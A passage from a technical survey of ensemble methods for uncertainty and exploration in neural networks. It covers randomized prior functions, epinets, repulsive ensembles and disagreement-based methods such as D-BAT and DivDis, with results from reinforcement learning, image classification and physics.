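In the cartpole swing-up task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent earns reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and centred. Moving the cart incurs a penalty of 0.1, so an agent that has only received penalties estimates that staying still is best. The ensemble with added priors learned the task. An ensemble without priors, a single network with random actions, and D4PG, a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time, never earned any positive reward. This comparison did not include anchoring. The agent settled on staying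 still when the prior scale was small, and needed more data to override the prior when it was large.

The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. To save computation, the members were heads on a shared image-processing network. Osband and colleagues varied the prior scale, averaged the results over three seeds, and found that the prior network could be critical to successful exploration.

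One hypothesis for why added functions beat anchored weights is that a large network has far more weights than outputs, so pulling the weights toward their anchors may have little effect on the Q-values, while an added function changes them directly. Added functions may also help because they don't tie the anchors to the starting weights, which affect how well a network trains. The anchored ensemble used the same weights for both.

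The experiments don't test either explanation. The second also suggests the comparison was unfavourable to anchoring, since Pearce and colleagues later got better results by drawing the anchors separately from the starting weights. The chain results therefore show that added functions beat one version of anchoring, perhaps not the best one.

### Priors designed to differ

Two random functions may happen to be similar, so Weng and Li train the prior networks to differ before the agent starts learning. They repeatedly sample a random state, pick one member and adjust its prior network to reduce

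J = −D − α₁C + α₂B

Here D measures how far the member's preferences between actions are from the ensemble's median, capped at 0.1. C is the squared curvature of its Q-values, and B is their squared size, included to keep the priors from growing too large. The weights α₁ and α₂ were 1 and 0.1. Weng and Li then freeze the priors and train the agent as usual.

Another test used a different chain, where the agent must reproduce a hidden sequence of N binary actions and the first mistake ends the episode. Within 5,000 episodes, random actions solved chains of up to 11 steps. Ten-member ensembles did better, and the one with designed priors solved a chain of 17 steps, which has 131,072 possible sequences. The ensemble with random priors needed about as many episodes as the one without priors.

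This seems to conflict with the 2018 results, but the agents differed. On this task, Weng and Li's agents switched members at every step instead of every episode, which makes it harder to follow one member's plan over a long distance. Their random priors also had no adjustable scale. On three standard control tasks, the ensembles with designed priors learned fastest, but all the ensembles ended with similar scores on two of them.

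### Mixed results in 2026

Diaz-Bone and colleagues used an ensemble with ordinary random-network priors and Thompson sampling as a baseline in three tasks without rewards. They measured how much of the state space each agent visited. The ensemble did well in a spiral maze but brought little benefit on a simulated running robot or on DeepSea, a 50 × 50 version of the 2018 chain grid. The DeepSea runs lasted 500,000 steps, or about 10,000 episodes, compared with the 500,000 episodes allowed in 2018.

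Part of the trouble, in their analysis, is that the prior leaks into the reward. If Q is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed function p, the trainable part learns as if the reward for moving from state s to state s′ were

r + γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a)

where r is the real reward, a and a′ are the actions in the two states, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The random function's change from one state to the next therefore acts as noise in the reward, and the error spreads to earlier states as learning continues.

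Their own method, DEVOTE, uses separate networks to learn the value of the real rewards, to cancel the prior on visited states, and to carry the uncancelled remainder back from later states. DEVOTE visited more of the state space than every baseline in the maze and on the robot, and it matched the best baseline on DeepSea. Almost any random prior worked for DEVOTE on DeepSea, which suggests that the simpler ensemble failed there because of how it was trained, not the shape of its priors.

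### Exploration is not calibration

An ensemble's spread is calibrated if it matches the typical size of the errors, but good exploration doesn't require calibration. The agent needs some member to overvalue an unfamiliar state, and if the spread is too wide, the main harm is wasted time. Weng and Li's priors, for instance, differ as much as their loss function allows before the agent has seen any data. These priors help exploration, and Weng and Li suggest that they also improve the uncertainty estimates. Their results can't support that suggestion, because they measured only rewards, episodes and how often the agent explored.

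DEVOTE is an even clearer example. Carrying the remainders back with their signs preserves a full distribution over possible value functions, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the agent explored better when they carried back the absolute values, which discards that distribution.

They tested calibration separately, by estimating the value of a fixed cartpole strategy. They checked whether uncertainty was higher in states the strategy rarely visits and whether it correlated with the actual error in the value estimate. Training the components separately, with signs preserved, improved both measures at every length scale they tried. This is direct evidence, though from one task, that the training procedure affects whether a random prior's spread tracks real error.

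In supervised learning, joint predictions allow a broader test because they assign probabilities to several answers at once. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drawing that people may label a rabbit or a duck. If both members of a two-member ensemble give even odds, the probability that two people both say "rabbit" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one member is certain that everyone says "rabbit" and the other that everyone says "duck", the probability is 0.5. In both cases, the predicted probability that one person says "rabbit" is 0.5.

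The loss for a joint prediction is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual answers, so lower is better. If both people say "rabbit", the loss is 0.69 for the members who disagree and 1.39 for those who agree. If the two people give different answers, the loss for the disagreeing members is infinite, because they gave that outcome a probability of zero. Joint loss can therefore penalize arbitrary disagreement as well as missing disagreement. Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that a low enough joint loss leads to near-optimal decisions, while a low loss on single predictions can occur with decisions no better than random guessing.

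*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used this score to isolate the effect of added priors. On synthetic classification problems with 100 input dimensions, ensembles with and without priors were both indistinguishable from a single network on single predictions. On joint predictions, plain ensembles did somewhat better than a single network, and ensembles with priors did significantly better than plain ones. Results were similar for 100-member ensembles on the CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over training sets of 10 to 50,000 images.

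These gains depended on tuning, since Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the best settings, including the prior scale, separately for each problem. When they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in half of the CIFAR-10 classes, the priors made almost no difference, even at the best scale, though bootstrapping helped. The results are good evidence that a well-tuned prior can add informative disagreement, but they come mostly from test inputs similar to the training inputs.

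### One network in place of many members

Full ensembles are expensive, so Osband, Wen and colleagues propose epistemic neural networks, which take a random index z as a second input. Varying z while keeping x fixed shows the uncertainty about x. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z is the number of a member. Their main design, the epinet, attaches a small network to a large one:

output = base(x) + learnable(h, z) + prior(h, z)

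where h stands for features taken from the base network, such as its last hidden layer. The prior part is random and fixed, as in a randomized prior function, and training the epinet does not change the base network.

Adding an epinet to a trained ResNet, a standard image classifier, gave much better joint predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than an ensemble of 100 ResNets. The combined model had fewer parameters than two ResNets, and its predictions for single images barely differed from the original ResNet's. The ensemble had no prior functions, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fixed random part. On synthetic problems, the epinet kept its advantage over ensembles that did have prior functions. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) repeats the comparison on shifted data and again finds that the epinet's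 joint predictions are much better than those of a single ResNet or an ensemble.

### Uncertainty from imitating random functions

When every reward is zero, the trainable network learns only to cancel a random function, and the sum of the two is its remaining error. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of error as an uncertainty estimate for any task. The method draws several random networks and trains a separate network to imitate each of them on the training inputs. The uncertainty at a new input is the mean squared imitation error there, which does not depend on the real answers.

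The paper proves that these estimates are conservative, meaning that they never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner. The reason is that no imitator can beat the best possible prediction. Let p be a random function from the prior, let m(x) be the posterior mean of p(x) given its values on the training inputs, and let h(x) be any other prediction from the same values. Then, averaging over p,

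mean of (p(x) − h(x))² = posterior variance + mean of (m(x) − h(x))²

and the last term can't be negative.

Applying the result from imitation to the real task requires a posterior variance that depends only on the training inputs, not their answers. This holds for a Gaussian process with a known noise level, and very wide random networks approximate such a process. If the real answers are noisy, the values to imitate need the same noise. The identity holds for the average over all possible draws of p, so an estimate from a few networks can be too low by chance.

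A network that failed to imitate anything, and so gave high uncertainty everywhere, would also satisfy the bound. The paper therefore proves that the estimates shrink to zero as data accumulate. But the Bayesian learner in the guarantee has the same prior as the random networks. If that prior is wrong for the task, even a conservative estimate can be smaller than the real error.

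## How does a repulsion term keep members apart?

A repulsion term makes each training step compare the ensemble members and push apart those that are similar. Members with anchors or fixed prior functions train separately, so nothing stops two of them from ending up alike.

D'Angelo and Fortuin start from the usual update, which moves member i's weights wᵢ a small step in the direction that makes them more probable given the data. They then subtract a repulsion term:

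step for member i ∝ ∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to wᵢ, meaning the direction of steepest increase. The kernel k measures how similar two members are, and both sums run over all members, including i itself. The usual choice is

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h)

which equals 1 for identical members and falls towards zero as they separate. The width h sets how quickly it falls. Moving closer to another member raises the kernel, so its gradient points towards that member, and subtracting the gradient moves wᵢ away.

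### Two members on a line

Suppose two members each have a single weight, the weights are a distance d apart, and the kernel width h is 1. The kernel between the members is then k = exp(−d²). Each member's kernel with itself is 1 and has zero gradient, so the push on each member has size 2dk/(1 + k).

| Distance | Kernel | Push on each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
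| 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

The repulsion term does not push two identical members apart, because there is no direction in which to separate them, so the members still need different random starts. The push fades quickly beyond a distance of about 1.

The data pull the members back together. If the posterior for the weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, ordinary training takes both members to 0. With repulsion, they settle where the push and pull balance, at about −0.52 and +0.52, which gives a variance of 0.27, well below the correct value of 1. The amount of disagreement depends on the kernel width as well as the posterior. A width of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.09, and with a width of 2 or more the members collapse to 0 as if there were no repulsion.

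A fixed width is hard to choose for a real network because distances grow with the number of weights. Two networks that differ by 0.1 in each of a million weights have a squared distance of 10,000, and exp(−10,000) is effectively zero. D'Angelo and Fortuin use the median heuristic, which sets the width based on the median distance between members and adjusts it as they move. In their experiments, this worked better than tuning one constant to use throughout training.

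A simple version of the rule shows why. If h equals d², where d is the distance between the two members on the line, the kernel stays at 0.37 and the push becomes 0.54/d. At a distance of 3, the push is 0.18 instead of 0.0007. For a posterior with variance v, the members settle at a variance of 0.27v, which is still too small but is proportional to v.

### The link to the posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin's main theoretical claim is that this update turns an ensemble into a proper Bayesian method. Imagine so many members that they form a cloud in weight space with density ρ. Let each one move in the direction

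∇ log p(w | data) − ∇ log ρ(w)

that is, towards probable weights and away from crowded ones. The cloud stops changing only when its density equals the posterior. In technical terms, the motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow: it reduces the mismatch between the two distributions (their KL divergence) along the steepest path, where the distance between distributions depends on how far probability has to move.

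With a finite ensemble, the density ρ is unknown, but a standard way to estimate it is to place a kernel on each member and sum the kernels. The repulsion term is the gradient of the logarithm of that sum. This derivation determines the term's form and strength, which would both be arbitrary in a penalty designed only to encourage variety.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many members, where the density estimate becomes exact. Practical ensembles usually have five to ten members and far more local optima to cover, as Steger, Knoll and colleagues point out in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). The approximation error can be visible even with a large ensemble on an easy problem. When D'Angelo and Fortuin used 100 members to sample from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the methods they described as fitting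 almost perfectly included two more elaborate estimates of the density gradient but not the simple kernel sum. Convergence to the posterior helps only if the posterior is the right target, which depends on the prior.

The idea of repelling samples from one another comes from Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016. In that method, each member follows a weighted average of all the members' gradients, with the members most similar to it counting most, and a kernel term pushes it away from the others. D'Angelo and Fortuin object to the averaging because members that are close in weight space may be heading for different optima, so a direction that is good for one may be bad for its neighbour. Their update uses each member's gradient without averaging, so removing the repulsion gives a standard ensemble.

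### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Repulsion between weights can fail to make members disagree, because different weights can encode the same function. Both rescaling and reordering hidden units can change the weights without changing the function. For example, take a unit that multiplies its input by 2, outputs zero if the result is negative, and has an outgoing weight of 3. It contributes 6x for a positive input x and zero otherwise, and so does a unit with weights 1 and 6. The squared distance between the two pairs of weights is 10, so with a width of 1 the kernel is about 0.00005, and the repulsion term counts two copies of one function as already far apart. Reordering adds to the problem, since the units of a single hidden layer of 50 can appear in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders.

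In 2019, Ziyu Wang and colleagues moved Stein variational gradient descent into function space to close this loophole, and D'Angelo and Fortuin do the same for their update. One step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs and list each member's outputs on them.
2. Apply the kernel to these lists of outputs instead of to the weights.
3. Work out how each output should change to fit the data better and to move away from the other members' outputs.
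4. Convert the desired changes into changes of weights by backpropagation, the procedure that ordinary training uses for its errors.

The update also requires a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate the one implied by their prior on the weights, though one could use a Gaussian process instead.

Ideally the kernel would compare two functions on every possible input, but D'Angelo and Fortuin compare them on batches of training data, where fitting the labels pushes all members towards the same answer. The update doesn't measure what the members do on other inputs, so their behaviour off-distribution changes only as a side effect.

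Repulsion on the training images can miss the difference between a member that classifies the red threes and green eights by colour and one that classifies them by shape. The kernel on those images can still equal 1 for this pair, just as it does for two members that both use colour, so the update doesn't favour the mixed pair. The repulsion can separate the members' confidence, so that one gives a red three a 0.99 probability of being a three and another gives it 0.9. But this disagreement on familiar images needn't carry over to a green three.

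### From toy curves to photographs

In low dimensions the side effect can be strong. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained 50 small networks on 90 noisy points from a curve, in two clusters with a gap between them. They compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian networks. The plain ensemble and the methods with weight-space repulsion failed to show the uncertainty in the gap. Both function-space methods came close to the reference, even though the kernel compared outputs only at training points, probably because small differences in height and slope at the edges of the clusters grow across the gap.

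On a two-dimensional classification task, the weight-space methods were again overconfident, and their members seemed to collapse to a single classifier. This time the function-space version of Stein variational gradient descent was also overconfident away from the data. Only D'Angelo and Fortuin's own function-space updates avoided this overconfidence. Each of these toy results comes from one random seed.

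The results of both image experiments are averages over five seeds. One experiment used 50 small networks trained on the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images. The other used 20 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Fortuin scored each image by the entropy of the averaged prediction and by disagreement, measured as the squared distance between the members' probabilities and their average. The table gives the AUROC of each score when the repulsion term uses the simple kernel sum.

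| Training data and score | No repulsion | Weight space | Function space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Fashion-MNIST, disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |

Function-space repulsion made both disagreement and entropy better detectors of unfamiliar images for the clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, it made disagreement a better detector but entropy a worse one, and the loss was larger than the gain. The plain ensemble's entropy was still the best detector on CIFAR-10. Without repulsion, entropy was about 2.2 times as high on house numbers as on familiar photographs, compared with about 2.0 times with repulsion. This would fit a method that mainly separates members on the training images.

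Weight-space repulsion had little effect. On CIFAR-10, the plain ensemble disagreed 1.67 times as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. No weight-space variant had a higher ratio, and the function-space variants lost a little accuracy. These results don't support D'Angelo and Fortuin's claim that all their variants improve on standard ensembles in accuracy and diversity. Another baseline, an ensemble whose members used different strengths of weight decay, achieved much of the benefit without repulsion. Its disagreement scored 0.981 on the clothing pictures and 0.743 on CIFAR-10.

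### Which inputs to repel on

Steger and colleagues argue that function-space repulsion had given disappointing results on large image tasks because researchers applied it to the wrong inputs. Their repulsive last-layer ensemble keeps the function-space kernel but computes it on a separate set of images that need no labels. It also takes much less compute than a full ensemble, because its members are ten linear heads that replace the last layer of a frozen, trained network. If the network passes 512 features to the last layer and there are ten classes, each head has 5,130 weights.

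This design allows a clean comparison, because the frozen network stays the same while the repulsion inputs change. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the heads' disagreement on three unfamiliar image collections was:

| Inputs for the repulsion | TinyImageNet | Places365 | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, a related photo collection | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
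| Training images cut into patches and shuffled (two versions) | 0.86, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.87 |
| None, five full networks instead of heads | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Repelling on the training images gave an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that the heads disagreed more about familiar photographs than about unfamiliar ones, as the repulsion had trained them to do. It also raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from about 1% to nearly 6%. With CIFAR-100 as the repulsion set, ten linear heads matched five full networks, but improved only modestly on heads without repulsion.

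These figures are much worse than those of D'Angelo and Fortuin, who also applied repulsion on CIFAR-10 training images and found that disagreement became a slightly better detector. The designs differ in several ways. For instance, full networks can change their features, while linear heads on a frozen network can only reweight the features they receive. Neither paper tests which difference explains the gap in results.

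Shuffled patches are meant for cases where no other images are available, since shuffling destroys an object's shape but keeps its colours and textures. The evidence for them is mixed. In the table they mostly did worse than no repulsion at all, although Steger and colleagues say that they work about as well as real unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, however, one version of the method raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 on Places365 and from 0.86 to 0.90 on Texture. Repelling on TinyImageNet instead raised it to 0.82 on Places365 and 0.90 on Texture, and from 0.86 to 0.94 on house numbers.

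Repulsion succeeded most clearly on a harder test, distinguishing ambiguous digits from images unlike the familiar digits. Both can make an averaged prediction uncertain, but only the unfamiliar images should make members disagree. Disagreement separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.939 for five full networks, 0.962 for heads without repulsion and 0.995 for heads trained with repulsion on eMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters. The unfamiliar test images came from other collections, so the heads had learned to disagree about more than eMNIST. A competing method that uses no ensemble, and scores an image by how common its features are in the training data, did slightly better.

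Steger and colleagues also tried repulsion between the weights of the heads. The results were almost identical to those without repulsion, which agrees with D'Angelo and Fortuin's figures for full networks.

### Repelling input gradients

Another option is to keep the training inputs but repel members by their input gradients instead of their outputs, as Trinh and colleagues proposed in 2023. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image, they show which pixels a prediction currently depends on.

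In the linear version of the coloured digits, the colour score c and the shape score s are always equal in training, so a kernel on outputs can't distinguish a rule that outputs c from one that outputs s. A kernel on gradients can, because the gradient with respect to (c, s) is (1, 0) for the colour rule and (0, 1) for the shape rule. The squared distance between these gradients is 2, so a kernel with a width of 1 has a value of 0.14, compared with 1 for two members that both follow the colour rule. Repulsion between gradients can therefore reward a switch from colour to shape even when the training data contains no green threes.

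The model in the example receives only two scores, whereas a network receives thousands of pixels. Two members could satisfy the repulsion term by responding differently to background pixels that are irrelevant to the digit. Gradients at the training images also describe the members' functions only very close to those images.

### Particle physics

Physicists now regularly use repulsive ensembles and have run some of the most careful tests of calibration. One application uses a fast network in place of slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. In *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on about 770,000 simulated collisions and rewrote the repulsive update as a loss function so that standard training software can handle it.

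The calibration check divides each error by the estimated uncertainty. If the uncertainty is right, these ratios follow a normal distribution with variance 1. By this test, the disagreement among 128 members accurately estimated individual members' errors, both with the full training set and with a tenth of it. A Bayesian network trained on the full set was overconfident by roughly a factor of two.

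However, the result is little evidence for repulsion, because Bahl and colleagues found that the kernel had hardly any impact. This may be because their loss averages the misfit over the training examples but divides the repulsion by the total number of examples, N, as the Bayesian derivation requires. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the repulsion is tiny compared with the misfit term. The calibrated spread seems to come from the random starts.

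Their ensembles were miscalibrated in one way, because the part of the uncertainty that comes from the members' noise estimates was far too large. The average of many members is more accurate than any single one, but the noise estimates still describe single members. Multiplying the estimates by a fitted constant of 0.27 fixed this.

A follow-up by Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, again found that the strength of the repulsion made a negligible difference on large datasets. When they cut a gap into the training data, the ensembles' uncertainty revealed the gap, but so did that of a Bayesian network and of evidential regression, which predicts its own uncertainty without an ensemble.

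Repulsion seems to matter more where data are scarce. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that must fit noisy measurements and obey a known equation, some of whose constants may be unknown. The kernel compares both the members' functions and their estimates of the constants. On one test equation, the ensemble without repulsion gave new data a likelihood so far below that of the repulsive ensembles that the plot leaves it out. This effect is much larger than in any of the image or collision experiments, though it was found on a single equation.

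### Astronomy and tests outside the training range

Telescopes that search for exploding stars flag whatever differs between new and old images, but most of these detections are artefacts. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to tell real changes from artefacts and compared several kinds of uncertainty on 4,820 detections. Function-space repulsion slightly improved the averaged probabilities, lowering the calibration error from 0.0535 to 0.0511 and the negative log-likelihood from 0.314 to 0.308.

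Disagreement was slightly less informative in the repulsive ensemble than in the plain one. A useful uncertainty should be higher for faint detections and for supernovae observed long before or after their peak. The rank correlation between disagreement and signal strength weakened from −0.290 in the plain ensemble to −0.271 in the repulsive one, and the correlation with time from peak brightness fell from 0.221 to 0.198. These differences are small and reported without error bars, but both would be expected if some of the added disagreement were arbitrary variation. A method that needs less computation, Monte Carlo dropout applied to two networks trained together, had the lowest calibration error, 0.0375.

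Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list further uses of repulsive ensembles, including calibrating energy measurements in particle detectors and estimating cosmological parameters. They also ran two small comparisons. In one, a classification task with two interlocking crescents of points, ten repulsive members had a calibration error of 0.041, against 0.052 for ten ordinary ones. These errors varied by 0.010 and 0.019 respectively between random seeds, so the improvement could be due to chance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a calibration error of 0.032 on the same task.

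Haußmann and colleagues tested regression predictions outside the range of the training data. They compared a repulsive ensemble with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. Inside the training range, all four methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the test included points beyond that range, none of the methods' intervals did. They attribute this to the modelling assumptions, which determine the size of the uncertainty where there are no data.

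## How are members trained to disagree on unlabelled inputs?

Suppose someone has collected unlabelled images of green threes and red eights. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape disagree on every one of these images, so the images can be used to separate the two rules, though not to determine which is right. Two methods from 2022, D-BAT and DivDis, use an unlabelled set in this way.

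Repulsive ensembles can also use unlabelled images, but their update comes from a posterior, which in theory determines how far apart the members should be. D-BAT and DivDis have no such target, so the user sets the strength of the disagreement with a penalty weight and hopes that at least one member will learn the right feature.

### Contradicting an earlier member

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduce D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. It trains the members one after another. The first is an ordinary network. The second minimizes

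loss = misfit to the labels + α × agreement with the first member

where the misfit comes from the labelled data, the agreement from the unlabelled set, and α is the penalty weight. With two classes, A and B, the agreement on one unlabelled input is

−ln( p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₁(B) p₂(A) )

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first member gives to A, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the members would choose different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

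| First member's probability for A | Second member's probability for A | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.69 |

If the first member is confident, the loss keeps falling as the second member goes from undecided to confident in the opposite answer, so training pushes the second member to disagree confidently. If the first member is undecided, the second member's prediction doesn't affect the loss.

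With more than two classes, D-BAT can treat the new member's predicted class as A and all the others as B. From the third member onward, each new member minimizes its average agreement with all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the members simultaneously, but this was unstable and tended to lose the simplest rule, which they wanted to keep because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious.

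### Why the second member learns shape

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the missing rule in an idealized version of the coloured digits. Colour and shape each have two values, which are always paired the same way in training, and the first member classifies by colour alone. The unlabelled set contains green threes and red eights in equal numbers.

| Image | Colour member's answer | Second member's best answer | Reason |
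|---|---|---|---|
| Red three | Three | Three | Fits the label |
| Green eight | Eight | Eight | Fits the label |
| Green three | Eight | Three | Contradicts the colour member |
| Red eight | Three | Eight | Contradicts the colour member |

The second member's answers follow shape in every row, although no label fit shape better than colour. This result depends on the unlabelled set containing images in which shape and colour predict different labels.

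The proof treats a member as a list of four answers, but a real network can use thousands of pixels. If the unlabelled images came from a different camera, for example, the second member could classify images from the old camera by colour and apply the opposite colour rule to images from the new one. It would fit the labels and contradict the first member without learning anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature.

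### A worst-case bound on the error

D-BAT also has a theoretical motivation, which is to estimate how wrong the first member could be on new inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that some function is right on both the training data and the new inputs.
2. The first member's error rate on the new inputs is then the share of them on which it differs from that function.
3. That function fits the training data. The error rate therefore can't exceed the largest share on which any function that fits the training data differs from the first member.
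4. D-BAT trains the second member to be such a function, so its rate of disagreement with the first member estimates the bound.

If the second member disagreed with the first on 30% of the new inputs, and no function that fits the training data could disagree on more, the first member would be wrong on at most 30% of them.

The assumption in the first step fails if the labels change meaning between the two datasets, as they would if two hospitals classified borderline tumours differently. No function would then be right on both datasets, and the first member's error could exceed the bound. The fourth step is approximate because training may not find the function that disagrees most, which would make the estimate too low. Conversely, a network flexible enough to fit the training data and give any answer elsewhere could disagree with the first member on every new input, making the bound 100%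 and therefore useless.

Training with a smooth loss may also fail to produce the largest number of different answers. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two related disagreement losses can have this problem when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. Suppose a member choosing among three classes gives 1% to the class it should avoid. One of these losses is 0.70 if the member splits the rest evenly between the other two classes, but 2.31 if it gives 98% to one of them, although both predictions avoid the class equally well. Marchant and colleagues propose −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the class to avoid. This loss is 0.01 in both cases, and they prove that it leads to the right optimum when combined with the usual loss on the labelled data.

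Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no such guarantee. However, the loss reduces to their formula when there are two classes and the first member is completely certain.

### Independent heads instead of contradictory ones

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, is named after its two stages, "diversify" and "disambiguate". Its members are heads on one shared network, usually two, and they all train at once. The loss in the diversify stage has three parts:

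1. Each head's misfit to the labels.
2. The mutual information between each pair of heads' answers on the unlabelled set.
3. The mismatch between the proportions of labels that each head predicts on the unlabelled set and proportions that the user specifies, usually those of the training labels.

This mutual information measures how much one head's answer to a randomly chosen unlabelled input reveals about the other head's answer. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent, so that knowing one head answered "three", for example, gives no clue to what the other answered. The disagreement score of the same name is a different quantity, which measures how much a prediction depends on which member made it.

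The third part rules out a trivial solution. A head that predicts "three" for every unlabelled image is independent of the other heads, because a constant prediction carries no information about their predictions. If the user specifies equal proportions of threes and eights, that head incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Another trivial solution remains, in which two heads give even odds on every unlabelled image. They are also independent, and their average predictions have the right proportions, but their disagreement would be zero by the usual ensemble measure. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that DivDis has no term that pushes the heads towards confident answers, so a head may learn a blend of two features instead of either one. D-BAT's loss does favour confidence, as the drop from 0.69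 to 0.20 in the first table shows.

### What if one member always answers the opposite?

Lee and colleagues chose independence because two heads can disagree on every unlabelled image while using the same feature. For example, if one head classifies by colour and a second reverses that rule, they always give opposite answers, but the second head adds nothing useful.

The two losses treat this pair very differently. In the table, each member assigns a probability of 0.9 to its top answer, and the answers are equally common.

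| Answers on the unlabelled set | D-BAT's agreement loss | DivDis's mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| The same on half, independently of which label either prefers | 0.96 | 0 |
| Always opposite | 0.20 | 0.22 |

D-BAT rewards opposite answers more than any other pattern, whereas DivDis penalizes them exactly as much as identical answers, because in both cases one head's answer can be predicted from the other's.

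Pagliardini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same case and call mutual information the wrong measure. If the unlabelled set contains only green threes and red eights, the shape rule also contradicts the colour rule on every image, so DivDis would penalize the pair of rules it is meant to find. They tested this on points in a plane. Either the horizontal or the vertical position could explain the training labels, but the two rules conflicted on all the unlabelled points. With one member fixed to the first rule, maximizing disagreement selected the other rule, while minimizing mutual information selected a diagonal boundary that depended on both positions.

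Each objection is correct for a different kind of unlabelled set. In a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and shape, the colour and shape rules are independent, which DivDis rewards. D-BAT would still push the second member to contradict the colour member on red threes, even though the labels support the colour member's prediction there. Daniels and colleagues prove for two features that the correct pair of rules minimizes D-BAT's loss only if the rules disagree on every unlabelled input, and minimizes DivDis's loss only if the rules are independent on those inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already found this pattern in experiments in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*.

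### Choosing a member with a few labels

Once the heads differ, DivDis has to determine which one is right, and the unlabelled set can't answer that. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose:

- Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, have a person label the top few (16 by default), and keep the head that gets most of them right.
- Label a random sample, which a person can do before training.
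- Show a person heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on. This requires no new labels.

The first option needs the fewest labels because it uses them only on inputs where the heads disagree. If one head classifies by colour and the other by shape, one labelled green three is enough to choose between them.

For random samples, Lee and colleagues prove that the best of N heads has at least a 1 − δ chance of being chosen with

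m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and a 95% chance, this gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10. It is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments needed fewer. On images that pair a digit with a photograph, one label was enough when the heads' disagreement decided which image to label, and 32 were enough with random sampling.

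DivDis uses the disagreement between its heads to find informative questions to ask a person. After this stage, it predicts with a single head, so disagreement no longer provides a warning about each new input.

### D-BAT on digits, tumours and household objects

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two members on six image datasets. In the coloured-digit dataset, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. Two other artificial datasets placed a 0 or 1 above a second image, which showed clothing in one dataset and a car or truck in the other. The digit always matched the class of the lower image in training, but only the lower image determined the label in testing.

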